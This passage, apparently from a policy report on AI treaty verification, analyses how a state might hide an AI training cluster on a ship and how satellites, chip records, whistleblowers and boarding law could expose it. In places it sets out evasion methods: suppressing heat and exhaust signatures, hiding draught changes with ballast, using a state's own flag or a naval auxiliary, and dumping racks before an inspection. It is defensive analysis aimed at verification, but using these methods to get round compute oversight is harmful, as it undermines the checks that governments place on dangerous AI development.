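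Spreading the work across dozens of small wave-powered units is harder still. Each of Panthalassa's planned 200-kilowatt units could hold about 90 chips, too few to hold and train a very large model efficiently. The units would have to divide the model's layers among themselves and exchange data many times within each training step. Chin and colleagues write that training can tolerate delays of up to 100 milliseconds between machines, which may be true for sites that exchange updates occasionally but is doubtful for chips that split a single layer. Llama 3's largest model has 126 layers, and chips that split each layer would exchange data about four times per layer. At 100 milliseconds each, these roughly 500 exchanges would add 50 seconds to a step that should take about 10 seconds. Small units are much better suited to answering text queries, because each unit can work alone.

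## What sensors and records would show of a compute ship

A compute ship with enough fuel could work for months without a delivery and with hardly any link to land. It would still give off heat and exhaust, and building it would leave records and witnesses on shore. Many ordinary ships leave similar traces, so a searcher needs to know who can observe each trace and which innocent ships could also leave it.

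### A study of data centres on the seabed

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. It reviews the few underwater data centres that companies have built and roughly estimates what a much larger one would give off. The hypothetical cluster uses 150 to 200 MW and fills 75 to 100 steel pods, which cover 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed about 35 metres down. A cable from shore supplies power and data.

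They concluded that a state could manage the power and cooling but would struggle with repairs. Technicians in a large cluster often have to unplug, clean and reconnect optical links, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod on the seabed. A state could install many spare links and chips instead, but the training run would take much longer.

To estimate the heat trace, the team calculated how fast a current would have to flow to keep the water from warming by more than 0.3 °C, which they took as the most that would go unnoticed:

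200 MW ÷ (4.0 × 0.3 °C × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.17 metres a second.

It takes 4.0 megajoules to warm a cubic metre of seawater by 1 °C. The cluster is 100 metres wide, and its heat mixes into the top 10 metres of water. Coastal currents are usually much faster than 0.17 metres a second, so thermal satellites would probably miss the cluster. In nearly still water, such as a lake or sheltered inlet, a 150 MW cluster would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, or by 2.4 °C in summer, when the heat stays near the top.

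Sound works slightly better. The pods' transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a listening buoy could pick this up from roughly 5 to 20 kilometres away, but the buoy would usually have to be inside the suspected state's territorial waters. The US Navy's SOSUS network can detect faint sounds from hundreds of kilometres away, but it relies on a deep layer of water that carries sound well, and the pods would be in shallow water. Ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at these frequencies, so confirming that a sound came from a data centre would probably require sending an underwater drone to scan the seabed with sonar, and an alert host could detect the drone.

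Optical and radar satellites can image the preparations but can't detect the pods once they are on the seabed. Building the pods takes skills similar to those needed for full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can build. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a working cluster might stay completely hidden but that its construction or maintenance would probably reveal it. They think a cheating state would do better with an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

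A compute ship would need neither a pressure hull nor a cable, so the two best ways of detecting a seabed cluster don't apply to it. Technicians can also repair its racks in person. But it has to generate its own electricity and stay on the surface, where satellites can image it.

### Warm water around the hull

The same formula works for a ship if the speed is that of the water flowing past the hull. A ship that supplies 100 MW to its cluster burns fuel containing about 220 MW, and all of that ends up as heat. If it all went into the sea and mixed into water 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep, a current of 0.5 metres a second would give

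220 ÷ (4.1 × 0.5 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.11 °C.

In practice about 70 MW leaves through the funnels, so the true figure is lower:

| Water speed past the hull | Warming from 220 MW | Warming from 150 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m/s | 1.1 °C | 0.7 °C |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.11 °C | 0.07 °C |
| 2.6 m/s (5 knots) | 0.02 °C | 0.01 °C |

A drifting ship moves with the current, so water passes it slowly and it could warm the water around it more than an anchored ship in the same place. A crew worried about thermal satellites could keep the ship moving at a few knots, which would take little fuel compared with running the cluster.

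The mixing depth is the least certain number. Warm water floats, and a ship's outlets are normally only a few metres below the surface. If the heat stayed in the top 2 metres, the warming would be five times as large, or about 0.5 °C in the faster current. The plume might then be easier to detect than one from the seabed, unless the crew discharged the water through a long pipe.

For comparison, Teague and colleagues put natural temperature variation over time at 0.3 to 0.5 °C in the calmer ocean basins. In a single image, the searcher instead compares a patch of water with the water next to it, so a smaller difference might stand out. But currents, river water, sunshine, and coastal power stations and factories also create warm patches.

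Most thermal satellites would blur the plume. A plume 100 metres wide would be about as wide as one Landsat 8 thermal pixel. It would cover 13 percent of the width of a 750-metre VIIRS pixel, so a warming of 1.1 °C would appear as about 0.15 °C. Satellites have tracked warm water as far as 100 kilometres from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear power station, but that plant generates about 5,900 MW of electricity and releases perhaps 50 times as much heat as the ship would.

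The British company SatVu sells much sharper thermal images. Its HotSat-2 satellite entered commercial service on 29 June 2026 and takes images with 3.5-metre pixels by day and night, according to SatNews (2026). Teague and colleagues doubt HotSat-2 would help, because it works in the mid-wave infrared. Measuring the sea's actual temperature requires two longer wavelengths, which let analysts correct for water vapour in the air.

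That objection seems too strong for a surface ship, because a searcher only needs to know that the water is warmer beside the hull than farther away, not its exact temperature. SatVu's *Thermal Imagery* explains that the company's standard images record relative temperature, and one of them shows hot waste water entering the sea at the Ruwais refinery in the United Arab Emirates. Cooling water might leave a compute ship 5 °C warmer than it went in, so the first few tens of metres of the plume could show up. Nobody has published a test of this on a ship.

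### Hot funnels on a ship that isn't moving

The funnels should be easier to detect than the water because they would release about 70 MW of heat in exhaust gas from about ten engines, at several hundred degrees.

Thermal images have already revealed generators running at an AI data centre on land. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI was powering a cluster in Memphis with gas turbines. It had 35 turbines there but had applied for permits for only 15. The Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned a flight that April, and the thermal images showed heat coming from 33 of the 35 turbines, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025). Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes similar drone footage of xAI's turbines across the state line in Mississippi.

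Those cameras were much closer than a satellite, but satellite images can also show whether large machinery is running. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the HotSat-2 satellite imaged a Cuban refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. SatVu also markets its images to investors who want to know when a data centre has started operating. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) lists heat from rooftop chillers, substations and generators among the evidence. A ship cooled by seawater wouldn't have rows of hot chillers, so an analyst would have to rely mainly on heat from its funnels and engine-room vents.

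A hot funnel is normal on a moving ship, because a large merchant ship's engine can produce tens of megawatts at full speed. A cargo ship at anchor usually needs only a megawatt or two, so ten hot exhausts on a ship with no wake would be very unusual. The exceptions include drillships, floating oil-production vessels, power ships, and cruise ships, which may use about 10 MW at anchor. The world probably has only several hundred ships of the first three kinds. Each has distinctive deck equipment and usually works at a government-licensed site, so an analyst could check a suspicious one fairly quickly.

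Thermal images are useful for checking a ship that stays put, but each covers too little area for searching the ocean. A SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometres. An hour after a radar detection, a 12-knot ship could be anywhere in an area that would take about 100 scenes to cover. SatVu plans to have ten or more satellites within two to three years, which would allow up to 20 observations a day of important sites.

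Other thermal satellites cover more sea in less detail. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists software for finding ships in their images, including the 30-metre-pixel images from China's SDGSAT-1. But *SMPISD-MTPNet* (2024) reports that ships in such images have few recognisable features, and that clouds, reefs and long wakes make them harder to detect. The software might find a dark ship at night, as radar can, but an analyst could not count its funnels in the images.

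Some warships make their exhaust less conspicuous by mixing it with cold air, spraying it with seawater or releasing it near the waterline. A shipyard could also fit similar equipment to a compute ship, although ten large engines would need a lot of it.

### Whether a satellite can pick out the exhaust

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide (NO₂). The satellite instrument TROPOMI maps NO₂ worldwide once a day, in the early afternoon, with pixels of about 5.5 by 3.5 kilometres. The data are free.

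Georgoulias, Boersma and colleagues (2020) first showed that it could pick out single ships, in *Detection of NO2 pollution plumes from individual ships*. They used AIS to find 185 ships in part of the central Mediterranean on 2 July 2018, then calculated where the wind would have carried each ship's exhaust over the previous three hours. The calculated positions lined up well with streaks of NO₂ in the satellite data, and nearly all the streaks came from the largest ships. The team had chosen the day from a year of images for its ideal conditions, with a clear sky, light wind and a signal strengthened by sunlight reflecting off the sea.

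Results from ordinary days are weaker. Kurchaba (2024), in *Machine learning-based NO2 estimation from seagoing ships using TROPOMI/S5P satellite data*, trained software to tell 80-kilometre squares of sea that contained ships from squares that didn't. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, the best software scored about 0.71 in the Mediterranean and the Bay of Biscay, but only about 0.6 in the Arabian Sea and the Bay of Bengal. In the Mediterranean and the Arabian Sea, exhaust was detectable only from ships at least 150 metres long and moving at 10 knots or more. *Supervised segmentation of NO2 plumes from individual ships using TROPOMI satellite data* (2022) left out ships slower than 14 knots because many of them had no visible plume.

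Speed matters in these studies because faster ships burn more fuel. A compute ship burns a lot of fuel without moving, so these speed limits may not rule out a moored one. A typical marine diesel with no exhaust treatment emits perhaps 9 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, so 100 MW of generators would emit about 900 kilograms an hour. A large container ship with a dirtier type of engine, using 40 MW at sea, might emit about 550 kilograms an hour.

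Staying put would also make the ship easier to detect, because analysts could average many days of data. If the errors on different days are independent, averaging 25 clear days cuts the random error to a fifth. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA, 2026) uses satellite NO₂ data to map large power plants in Indonesia, although the individual measurements have an uncertainty of 25 to 60 percent. A month of data would plausibly reveal a 100 MW ship moored in clean air, but no published study has tried this.

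The method would work poorly near a port or a city. TIME reported an analysis of satellite data which found that, after xAI's Memphis cluster opened, peak NO₂ rose by 79 percent right beside the data centre but the average rose by only 3 percent. The operator could also clean the exhaust. Willison (2025) quotes a report that catalytic filters cut nitrogen oxides from gas turbines from 9 parts per million to 2. A similar cut would reduce the ship's emissions to about 200 kilograms an hour. Even a clear NO₂ signal would show only that something is burning fuel, not what the electricity is for.

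### A large ship that goes nowhere

A merchant ship makes money by moving cargo, so one that stays in the same place for months, burning fuel and receiving supply boats but never loading or unloading anything, needs another explanation. Anyone with AIS data or a series of satellite images can notice this pattern, and bad weather can hide it only briefly.

Loitering is a weak sign by itself, because ships do it for many innocent reasons. Traders rent tankers to store oil when they expect prices to rise. Owners lay up ships they can't find work for, sometimes for years. Drillships stay over a well for months and receive regular supply boats. The gas storage ship *Portovyy* spent almost five years in the Gulf of Finland. Loitering can still help narrow a long list of large ships to a shorter one worth photographing.

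Comparing a ship's heat with its apparent job helps a lot. A laid-up ship is cold, and a storage tanker at anchor runs only small generators and sometimes a boiler. If a ship looks like either of these but has ten hot exhausts, its heat doesn't match its supposed job.

Changes in draught might also help identify a compute ship. At 100 MW, the ship would burn about 13,300 tonnes of fuel a month. A medium-sized tanker with a waterline area of about 5,300 square metres would rise steadily by 2.5 metres over that month as it burned the fuel. A storage tanker normally rises or sinks in steps, when another ship comes alongside to transfer oil. The crew of a compute ship could hide the steady rise by pumping seawater into the ballast tanks, so a constant draught would not rule one out.

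Legitimate floating data centres may soon make a compute ship easier to disguise. Chernicoff (2026), in *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale*, describes several designs, including one from Atomarine. Atomarine's *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure* proposes barges of 75 to 100 MW with a gas-fuelled power vessel moored alongside. Each barge would have enough power for a cluster of about 100,000 H100-equivalents. No large floating data centre is operating yet, so one found at sea today would attract immediate attention. If dozens were operating legally, inspectors would need a register of them and some way of checking what each was computing.

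### The shipyard and the equipment orders

Building or converting the ship would probably take a year or more, during which it couldn't move.

Commercial satellites can photograph a shipyard every clear day. Analysts might see workers lifting generators aboard, adding funnels or cutting large openings for cooling water. A roof over the dock would hide most of this, as would doing the work inside a tanker's hull. The work would also look much like converting a tanker into a power ship. Satellite images are therefore better for recording which ship had the work done than for proving why. That record would be useful later if the ship changed its name or stopped broadcasting.

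Buying the equipment would leave records. A 100 MW ship needs about ten large generators, switchgear to distribute the power, and pumps and heat exchangers for the cooling water. Only a few companies make marine engines large enough to drive those generators, and they know where they deliver each engine and often service it afterwards. Shipyards and island power stations place similar orders, so an investigator would learn most from an order that didn't match its stated destination, such as ten engines for a power station that nobody was building.

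A merchant ship needs approval from a classification society, mainly because insurers and flag states require it. The society's engineers would review the plans and see halls full of server racks and far more generating capacity than a tanker needs. A government could avoid this outside review by using a naval auxiliary and having its own navy approve the design.

### Missing chips

The chips are the hardest part to buy without leaving a record. Few companies can make them, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments that controlled these companies' output could follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre.

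Records of existing chips are less complete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips made so far to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The 40,000 Blackwell Ultra chips in the larger cluster would be 4 percent of that million, so current records can't rule out such a cluster.

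Even if a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. A government could load chips aboard a ship and declare that they were in a warehouse. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in every declared data centre and then install cameras to make sure none leave. Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers in known places. A signal can't travel faster than light, so if a reply reaches the server within a thousandth of a second of the server sending its signal, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres away. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could send false replies from somewhere else, so the chips would need strong protection against tampering.

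The most important factor is when the chips were set aside. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) describes an agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. On the day it took effect, members would find and start tracking most existing chips, and they would register any cluster larger than 16 H100s. A state that expected such an agreement could set chips aside a year earlier, but they would gradually wear out and be hard to replace.

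Governments can use the number of missing chips to estimate how large a cluster to look for, but not to determine whether it is on a ship, since the chips could just as well be in a tunnel or a factory.

### Crews, technicians and other witnesses

A person who knows about the ship can name it and explain its purpose in one message, which no satellite can do. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and work by intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but how well they would work is uncertain because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

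About 40 to 50 people might work aboard the largest ship considered here. Others would buy the chips, install the racks, prepare the training run and receive the finished model. Suppose 250 people know enough to expose the project, and each has the same independent chance of reporting it in a year. If that chance is 0.1 percent, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22 percent.

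If it is 1 percent, the probability is 92 percent. Nobody knows which number is closer to the truth, and people's decisions aren't independent. A government would choose loyal staff, and colleagues who share a grievance might all talk.

MIRI argues that whistleblowers would probably expose a secret training network on land. The argument is weaker for a ship, because MIRI's example has tens of thousands of small sites, and technicians visit each one. A government could tell shipyard workers that they were building a power ship, then keep the crew aboard for the entire training run. It could also control the only satellite link and read the crew's messages, so an email like the one that exposed the tanker *Gale* might never get out.

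The crew would eventually come home, though, and some of the people involved would never leave land. Promises of money and safe residence abroad might persuade one of them to talk. Intelligence agencies could also recruit a supplier or break into the yard's computers. These methods would probably produce some false reports, so governments would need to check the reports with satellite images or an inspection.

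### Which traces deserve the most attention

This ranking puts evidence that could point to a secret cluster or identify the ship ahead of evidence that many ordinary ships produce. It is a judgement based on the figures above, because nobody has tested any of these methods on a real compute ship.

| Trace | First appears | Who could observe it | Innocent explanations | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
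| Insider reports | Before sailing | Whistleblower offices, intelligence agencies | Mistakes, false reports | Very strong, but may never come |
| Missing chips | Before sailing | Chip makers, inspectors | Poor records, resale | Strong for new chips, weak for old ones |
| Hot exhausts while stationary | In operation | Buyers of thermal images, patrol aircraft | Drillships, power ships, production vessels | Strong once someone has found the ship |
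| Yard work and equipment orders | Before sailing | Satellite companies, suppliers, classification societies | Power-ship conversions | Moderate |
| Months in one place without cargo | In operation | Anyone with AIS data or satellite images | Storage, lay-up, drilling | Weak alone |
| Nitrogen dioxide | In operation | Anyone, using free data | Other large ships, industry | Weak, possibly moderate if moored in clean air |
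| Warm water | In operation | Thermal satellite operators | Natural variation, power stations | Weak |
| Sound | In operation | Navies | Almost any ship with generators | Very weak |

Three of the four strongest traces appear before the ship sails, which favours governments that start collecting records early. However, the state that owned the ship might also control the shipyard, the chip records and the people who worked on the ship. Other governments would then depend more on spies and on what they could photograph from outside.

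A smaller cluster would be harder to detect at sea. At 10 MW, the warming in the table falls to about 0.01 °C in the faster current, and the exhaust heat is similar to that of a cruise ship at anchor. The ship would need only one or two large generators, which would hardly stand out in a shipyard's orders. It would still need about 4,500 chips and people who knew how to run them.

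## Boarding and inspecting a suspect ship

A thermal image may show ten hot funnels on a ship that isn't moving, but no satellite can show what is below its deck. Somebody has to go aboard to confirm that the ship carries an AI cluster. A foreign government's right to board depends on where the ship is, which flag it flies and who operates it.

### The right to board, from the high seas to the coast

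Under Article 92 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982), a ship on the high seas is subject only to its flag state's jurisdiction. Other governments may not stop it, search it or arrest its crew unless the flag state agrees or a treaty makes an exception.

The most important exception is the right of visit in Article 110. A warship may board a foreign merchant ship if there are reasonable grounds to suspect any of the following:

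- The ship is engaged in piracy.
- It is engaged in the slave trade.
- It is making unauthorised broadcasts, and the warship's state has jurisdiction over them.
- It has no nationality.
- It has the same nationality as the warship, although it flies another flag or refuses to show one.

The warship first sends an officer to check the ship's papers. If suspicion remains, the boarding party may examine the ship further. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship must be compensated for any loss.

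None of this applies to warships, which have complete immunity on the high seas under Article 95. Article 96 gives the same immunity to ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government service. Other governments therefore could not lawfully board a naval auxiliary carrying a secret cluster, even if they knew what it was doing. A state-owned ship that rented out its chips to paying customers would lose this protection.

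Coastal states have more power in their territorial seas, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Foreign ships may pass through, but their passage must be "continuous and expeditious", so a merchant ship that anchored there for weeks to run computers would give the coastal state grounds to act. If a foreign warship broke the rules on passage, the coastal state could only order it to leave.

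The exclusive economic zone extends from there to 200 nautical miles. The coastal state controls fishing, other natural resources and offshore installations in this zone, but Article 58 applies most of the high-seas rules on flags and boarding. Chin and colleagues point out that coastal states' jurisdiction over offshore data centres is untested in most countries, so it is unclear exactly how this would work for a compute ship. A barge moored for months might count as an installation that needs the coastal state's permission, though a drifting ship probably wouldn't.

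These powers help only if the compute ship is near someone else's coast. A government could instead keep it in its own territorial sea, where no other government may board it without permission.

### The seizure of the *Smyrtos*

Most of the recent boardings of Russia-linked tankers relied on doubts about the ship's flag. The *Smyrtos*, a 244-metre tanker under British and EU sanctions, had flown Cameroon's flag since December 2025. In June 2026 Cameroon removed it and 35 other shadow-fleet ships from its register after pressure from the EU, according to Lloyd's List. This left the ship without a nationality while it was carrying Russian oil, so it could be boarded under Article 110.

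British forces boarded the tanker on 14 June, after tracking it for several days. The defence secretary, Dan Jarvis, described the operation to Parliament in *Secretary of State for Defence on Russian Shadow Fleet interdiction* (2026). Royal Marines slid down ropes from helicopters at night, 25 miles south of the Isle of Wight, while the tanker was moving at 10 knots. They took control within minutes and met no resistance. The operation lasted six hours.

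The British government gave its legal grounds in *UK forces intercept Russian shadow fleet vessel for the first time*. Article 110 allowed the marines to board and check the flag. Once officials had established that the ship was stateless, they could use British law. The government listed its Russia sanctions regulations and police powers at sea as possible grounds. On 16 June a court ordered the captain held for trial on sanctions charges, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Court Holds Captain of Shadow Fleet Tanker for Trial*.

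Deciding what to do with the ship has taken much longer. *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 3 December it was still anchored off Weymouth with about 113,400 tonnes of crude aboard. The government had announced no date for moving it. A seized compute ship could cause a similar problem, because a 150 MW ship might set out with 60,000 tonnes of fuel. But its captors could end the training run at once by cutting the power, then take the chips ashore.

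### When a boarding ends with a check of the papers

Proving that a ship is stateless doesn't always lead to a seizure. On 1 December 2026, Spanish forces on the EU's naval mission Operation Atalanta boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* about 70 nautical miles off Oman, photographed its documents, confirmed that it had no valid flag and let it go (ABC News, *EU naval force boards vessel in the Indian Ocean*, 2026). The mission boarded under Article 110, which allows a nationality check but doesn't automatically allow a seizure over sanctions (gCaptain, *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding*, 2026). It could still pass what it learned to the authorities at the tanker's next port.

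Governments and lawyers disagree about what a state may do with a stateless ship. Some say any state may apply its own laws to the ship because no flag state has a right to object. Others say the boarding state also needs some connection with the offence. The British case avoids part of this dispute because the government had already made dealings in Russian oil an offence under British law. A navy that found an AI cluster on a stateless ship would probably need a similar law at home, and few countries, if any, have one.

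More boardings are likely. European countries seized more than a dozen suspected shadow-fleet tankers between January and early December 2026, according to Reuters figures in gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026). France boarded six in a year and, according to ABC News, released one in February after a penalty of several million euros. On 4 December, governments meeting in Paris promised to coordinate more boardings, but their statement gave them no new legal powers.

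### Why operators moved to the Russian flag

The risk of being boarded helped push shadow tankers from false flags to Russia's register. The Russian navy has also started escorting some vessels, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*. A foreign navy generally can't board a Russian-flagged ship without Russia's consent, and trying could start a fight with any escort.

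Article 92 forbids a ship to change flag during a voyage unless its ownership or registry really changes. Russia registered the *Marinera* during the chase, so the new flag may have been valid, but US forces seized the ship anyway. A powerful government may act on a disputed reading of the law, but doing so is riskier if another powerful government wants to defend the ship.

Whether other governments could lawfully board a compute ship therefore depends largely on who is behind it. If a company registered it in a small country, they could press that country to strike it off, as the EU did with Cameroon, and then board it as stateless. A false flag or a scrapped ship's identity would make the ship harder to identify but even easier to board. These grounds for boarding would not apply to a ship openly registered in the state that ran the cluster, which gives a government another reason to use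 its own flag and hide only the ship's purpose.

### Running a cluster is not a ground for boarding

Article 110's list doesn't include running computers, however large the cluster or dangerous the model. The closest item is unauthorised broadcasting, which covers radio or television programmes that a ship transmits to the general public in breach of international rules. A private satellite link to a data centre doesn't meet that definition.

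The broadcasting rule is still an encouraging precedent for adding a new ground for boarding. In the 1960s, pirate radio stations broadcast to Europe from ships outside territorial waters to avoid national licensing laws. The 1958 convention on the high seas gave no right to board a ship for unauthorised broadcasting, but governments added one in 1982. A compute ship would use the same gap in jurisdiction, although governments would need to agree much faster this time.

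Without a new rule, a navy that suspected a properly registered merchant ship would need the flag state's permission to board it. The navy could follow the ship on the high seas without permission. It could also wait for the ship to enter a port, where local officials can inspect it. But a ship that carries enough fuel for 90 days can finish its training run before it needs a port.

### What an agreement would have to add

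An agreement could start by requiring each flag state to **register any computing cluster above a set size aboard its ships**. The threshold might be 16 H100s, as in MIRI's proposed agreement. The state would issue a certificate for the ship to carry, and port officials, who already check ships' safety certificates, could check this one too. An unregistered cluster would itself be a breach, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what it had been computing.

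Boarding at sea would need **consent from flag states in advance**. A good model is a 2005 protocol to the IMO's convention on unlawful acts against the safety of navigation, which sets out how to board members' ships suspected of carrying nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The boarding state must ask the flag state first, but a flag state can declare in advance that it consents if it doesn't respond within four hours of acknowledging a request, or it can give general consent to such boardings. After a boarding, the flag state has the right to decide what happens to the ship, cargo and crew, unless it gives that right to the boarding state.

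An AI agreement that copied the protocol unchanged would have large gaps. The protocol excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and laid-up ships, which are three of the more attractive places to hide a cluster. Its four-hour deadline also applies only to flag states that have opted in, and an AI agreement would work better if the deadline applied to every member.

The EU's Operation IRINI, which enforces a UN arms embargo on Libya in the Mediterranean, is an example of boarding under special rules. Security Council Resolution 2292 lets it inspect suspect ships after a good-faith effort to obtain the flag state's consent. In a little over 11 months, it investigated more than 2,200 vessels but inspected only eight and diverted one. The other checks were much less intrusive, including 88 visits that it calls "friendly approaches". An AI agreement would probably also need far more checks of records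 and images than boardings.

Bad weather can delay an inspection, and a flag state's objection can end one early. In December 2021, a team from Operation IRINI reached a suspect merchant ship by helicopter after two days of rough seas, opened several containers and found nothing suspicious, according to Operation IRINI (2021). In November 2020, a German team on the same mission began searching the Turkish-flagged *Roseline A* after Turkey had not answered a request for consent. Turkey then objected, and the team left before finishing. An agreement should therefore specify whether a late refusal can stop an inspection that has begun.

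The third element is **challenge inspections**, which a single member can demand at a place of its choosing and the inspected state may not refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed them since 1997, but no member used them in its first 25 years, partly because a demand amounts to a public accusation. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival. With the minimum notice, a state can therefore delay access for up to five days after it is notified.

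Five days' notice may be too long for a ship. At 12 knots it could travel 1,440 nautical miles in that time, perhaps back to its own territorial sea. Its crew could also throw the evidence overboard. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fills about 56 racks, so the crew would have to dump one every two hours or so, which a team with a crane could do. The larger cluster fills about 556 racks, so they would have to dump one every 13 minutes. With four hours' notice, they would have to dump a rack about every four minutes for the smaller cluster and every 26 seconds for the larger one. Dumping the racks would at least end the breach, and the owner would lose roughly $160 million of hardware with the smaller cluster or $1.6 billion with the larger. A patrol aircraft or warship should watch the ship from the moment the demand goes out.

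Government ships would need a separate clause, because only the state that operates them can waive their immunity. States have accepted limited inspections of very sensitive vessels before. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's submarine bases and check how many warheads a chosen missile carried. The host could cover equipment that the inspectors did not need to see. A similar clause could require a naval auxiliary to show, probably in port, that it had no AI cluster, without opening its communications room.

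An agreement would bind only its members, so an operator could register a compute ship in a country that stayed out. The Security Council could authorise boardings of such ships, as it did for Libya, but any of its five permanent members could veto that. Some of those five are among the states best able to build a compute ship.

### What inspectors would look for aboard

Inspectors should start with the ship's main electrical switchboard. If the generators are producing far more power than an anchored cargo ship needs, inspectors can follow the thickest cables to see where it goes. They can follow the cooling pipes instead if the crew has shut the generators down. Large seawater pumps and heat exchangers far from the engine room would be another good clue.

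An inspector who entered the room containing the cluster would probably recognise it within a minute. Its racks stand in rows, with coolant hoses and thick bundles of optical cable, and look nothing like ordinary ship's equipment. The smaller cluster would take up about 560 square metres, roughly the area of two tennis courts.

Finding the room could take longer if the operator had used shipping containers. Chin and colleagues describe modules that hold 20 server racks each. AI racks are heavier, but four 40-foot containers could probably hold all 56 racks, and a large container ship carries thousands of containers. The power cables would still reveal them, because each container would draw nearly 2 megawatts, while a refrigerated one uses only a few kilowatts.

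If the crew cooperated, an hour aboard might be enough to find a large cluster. Searching a big ship with locked compartments and a hostile crew could take a day or more. The inspectors would then count the chips and record their serial numbers, which could show whether the chips were among those missing from the records. If the agreement allowed some uses of AI at sea, inspectors would also need to find out what the cluster had been used for. The crew could wipe the computers before anyone came aboard, so a rule against unregistered clusters would be much easier to enforce than a rule against particular training runs.

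## Estimating the chance that a compute ship stays unidentified for months

Searchers have to identify a compute ship among all the other ships before anyone can board it. No compute ship is known to have existed, so there is no data on how often they would succeed. A simple probability model can still show which numbers matter most and how much of the estimate is guesswork.

### The escape model

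Suppose that each time a satellite images the water around the ship, there is a probability *p* that software detects it. If it does, there is a probability *q* that the detection leads searchers to identify the ship and realise that it needs an inspection. The ship escapes a single pass with probability 1 − pq. If the passes are independent, its chance of escaping *N* of them is

(1 − pq)ᴺ.

All the inputs are assumptions, though some have better support than others:

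- *p* = 0.9. In tests by Paolo and colleagues, radar found more than 95 percent of ships over 50 metres long. The lower figure allows for lost images and bad conditions.
- There are five passes a month, roughly what the two Sentinel-1 radar satellites provide near the coast.
- *q* = 0.05, so one detection in 20 exposes the ship. This is a guess, and nobody has published a measurement that could replace it.

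With these inputs, pq is 0.045, so the ship escapes each pass with a probability of 0.955. Its chance of escaping all five passes in a month is 0.955⁵, or 79 percent. That falls to 50 percent after three months, about the length of the 90-day training run considered earlier, and to 25 percent after six.

A perfect radar would hardly change this. Raising *p* from 0.9 to 1 lowers the six-month figure only from 25 to 21 percent, because the radar was already detecting the ship nearly every time. Changes in *q* and in the number of passes have a much larger effect:

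| Chance of escaping for six months | 1 pass a month | 5 passes a month | 10 passes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.01 | 95% | 76% | 58% |
| q = 0.05 | 76% | 25% | 6% |
| q = 0.2 | 30% | 0.3% | Under 0.1% |

The ship would probably stay unidentified if *q* is 0.01, but would almost certainly be identified if *q* is 0.2. Both values are plausible, so the 25 percent figure is an illustration rather than a forecast.

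### How long the ship would need

The ship has to stay hidden only until it has finished its work, and that depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations. One sets the limit at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. At the chip speed and 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, the two sizes of ship would reach these limits after very different times:

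| Limit on a training run | 10 MW ship | 150 MW ship |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 4 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 26 days | 41 hours |
| 10²⁷ operations | 7 years | 170 days |

If the limit is 10²⁵, even the smaller ship could break it in 26 days, before searchers have had many chances to find it. Under the basic model, its chance of escaping for that long is about 82 percent. If the limit is 10²⁷, the smaller ship would have to escape more than 400 passes, which is practically impossible in the model. The larger ship would need nearly six months, with about a 27 percent chance of escaping for that long.

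The two proposals with the highest limit also cap how fast a cluster may run, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second. The 150 MW ship would exceed both caps as soon as all its chips were on, and the 10 MW ship would just exceed the lower one. A speed cap therefore lets inspectors act on the cluster's existence without waiting for a long training run, though it doesn't make the ship easier to find.

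### Why the passes aren't independent

A disguise that fools an analyst on one pass will probably fool the same analyst on later passes, but the formula treats each pass as an independent chance to expose the ship.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that searchers accept the ship as something ordinary, such as a storage tanker, and go on accepting it on every pass. In the other 70 percent of cases, the basic model applies. The chance of escaping for six months is then

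0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 ≈ 48 percent.

The chance that the ship stays unidentified is still 34 percent after a year, compared with 6 percent in the basic model, and it never falls below 30 percent however many images the satellites take.

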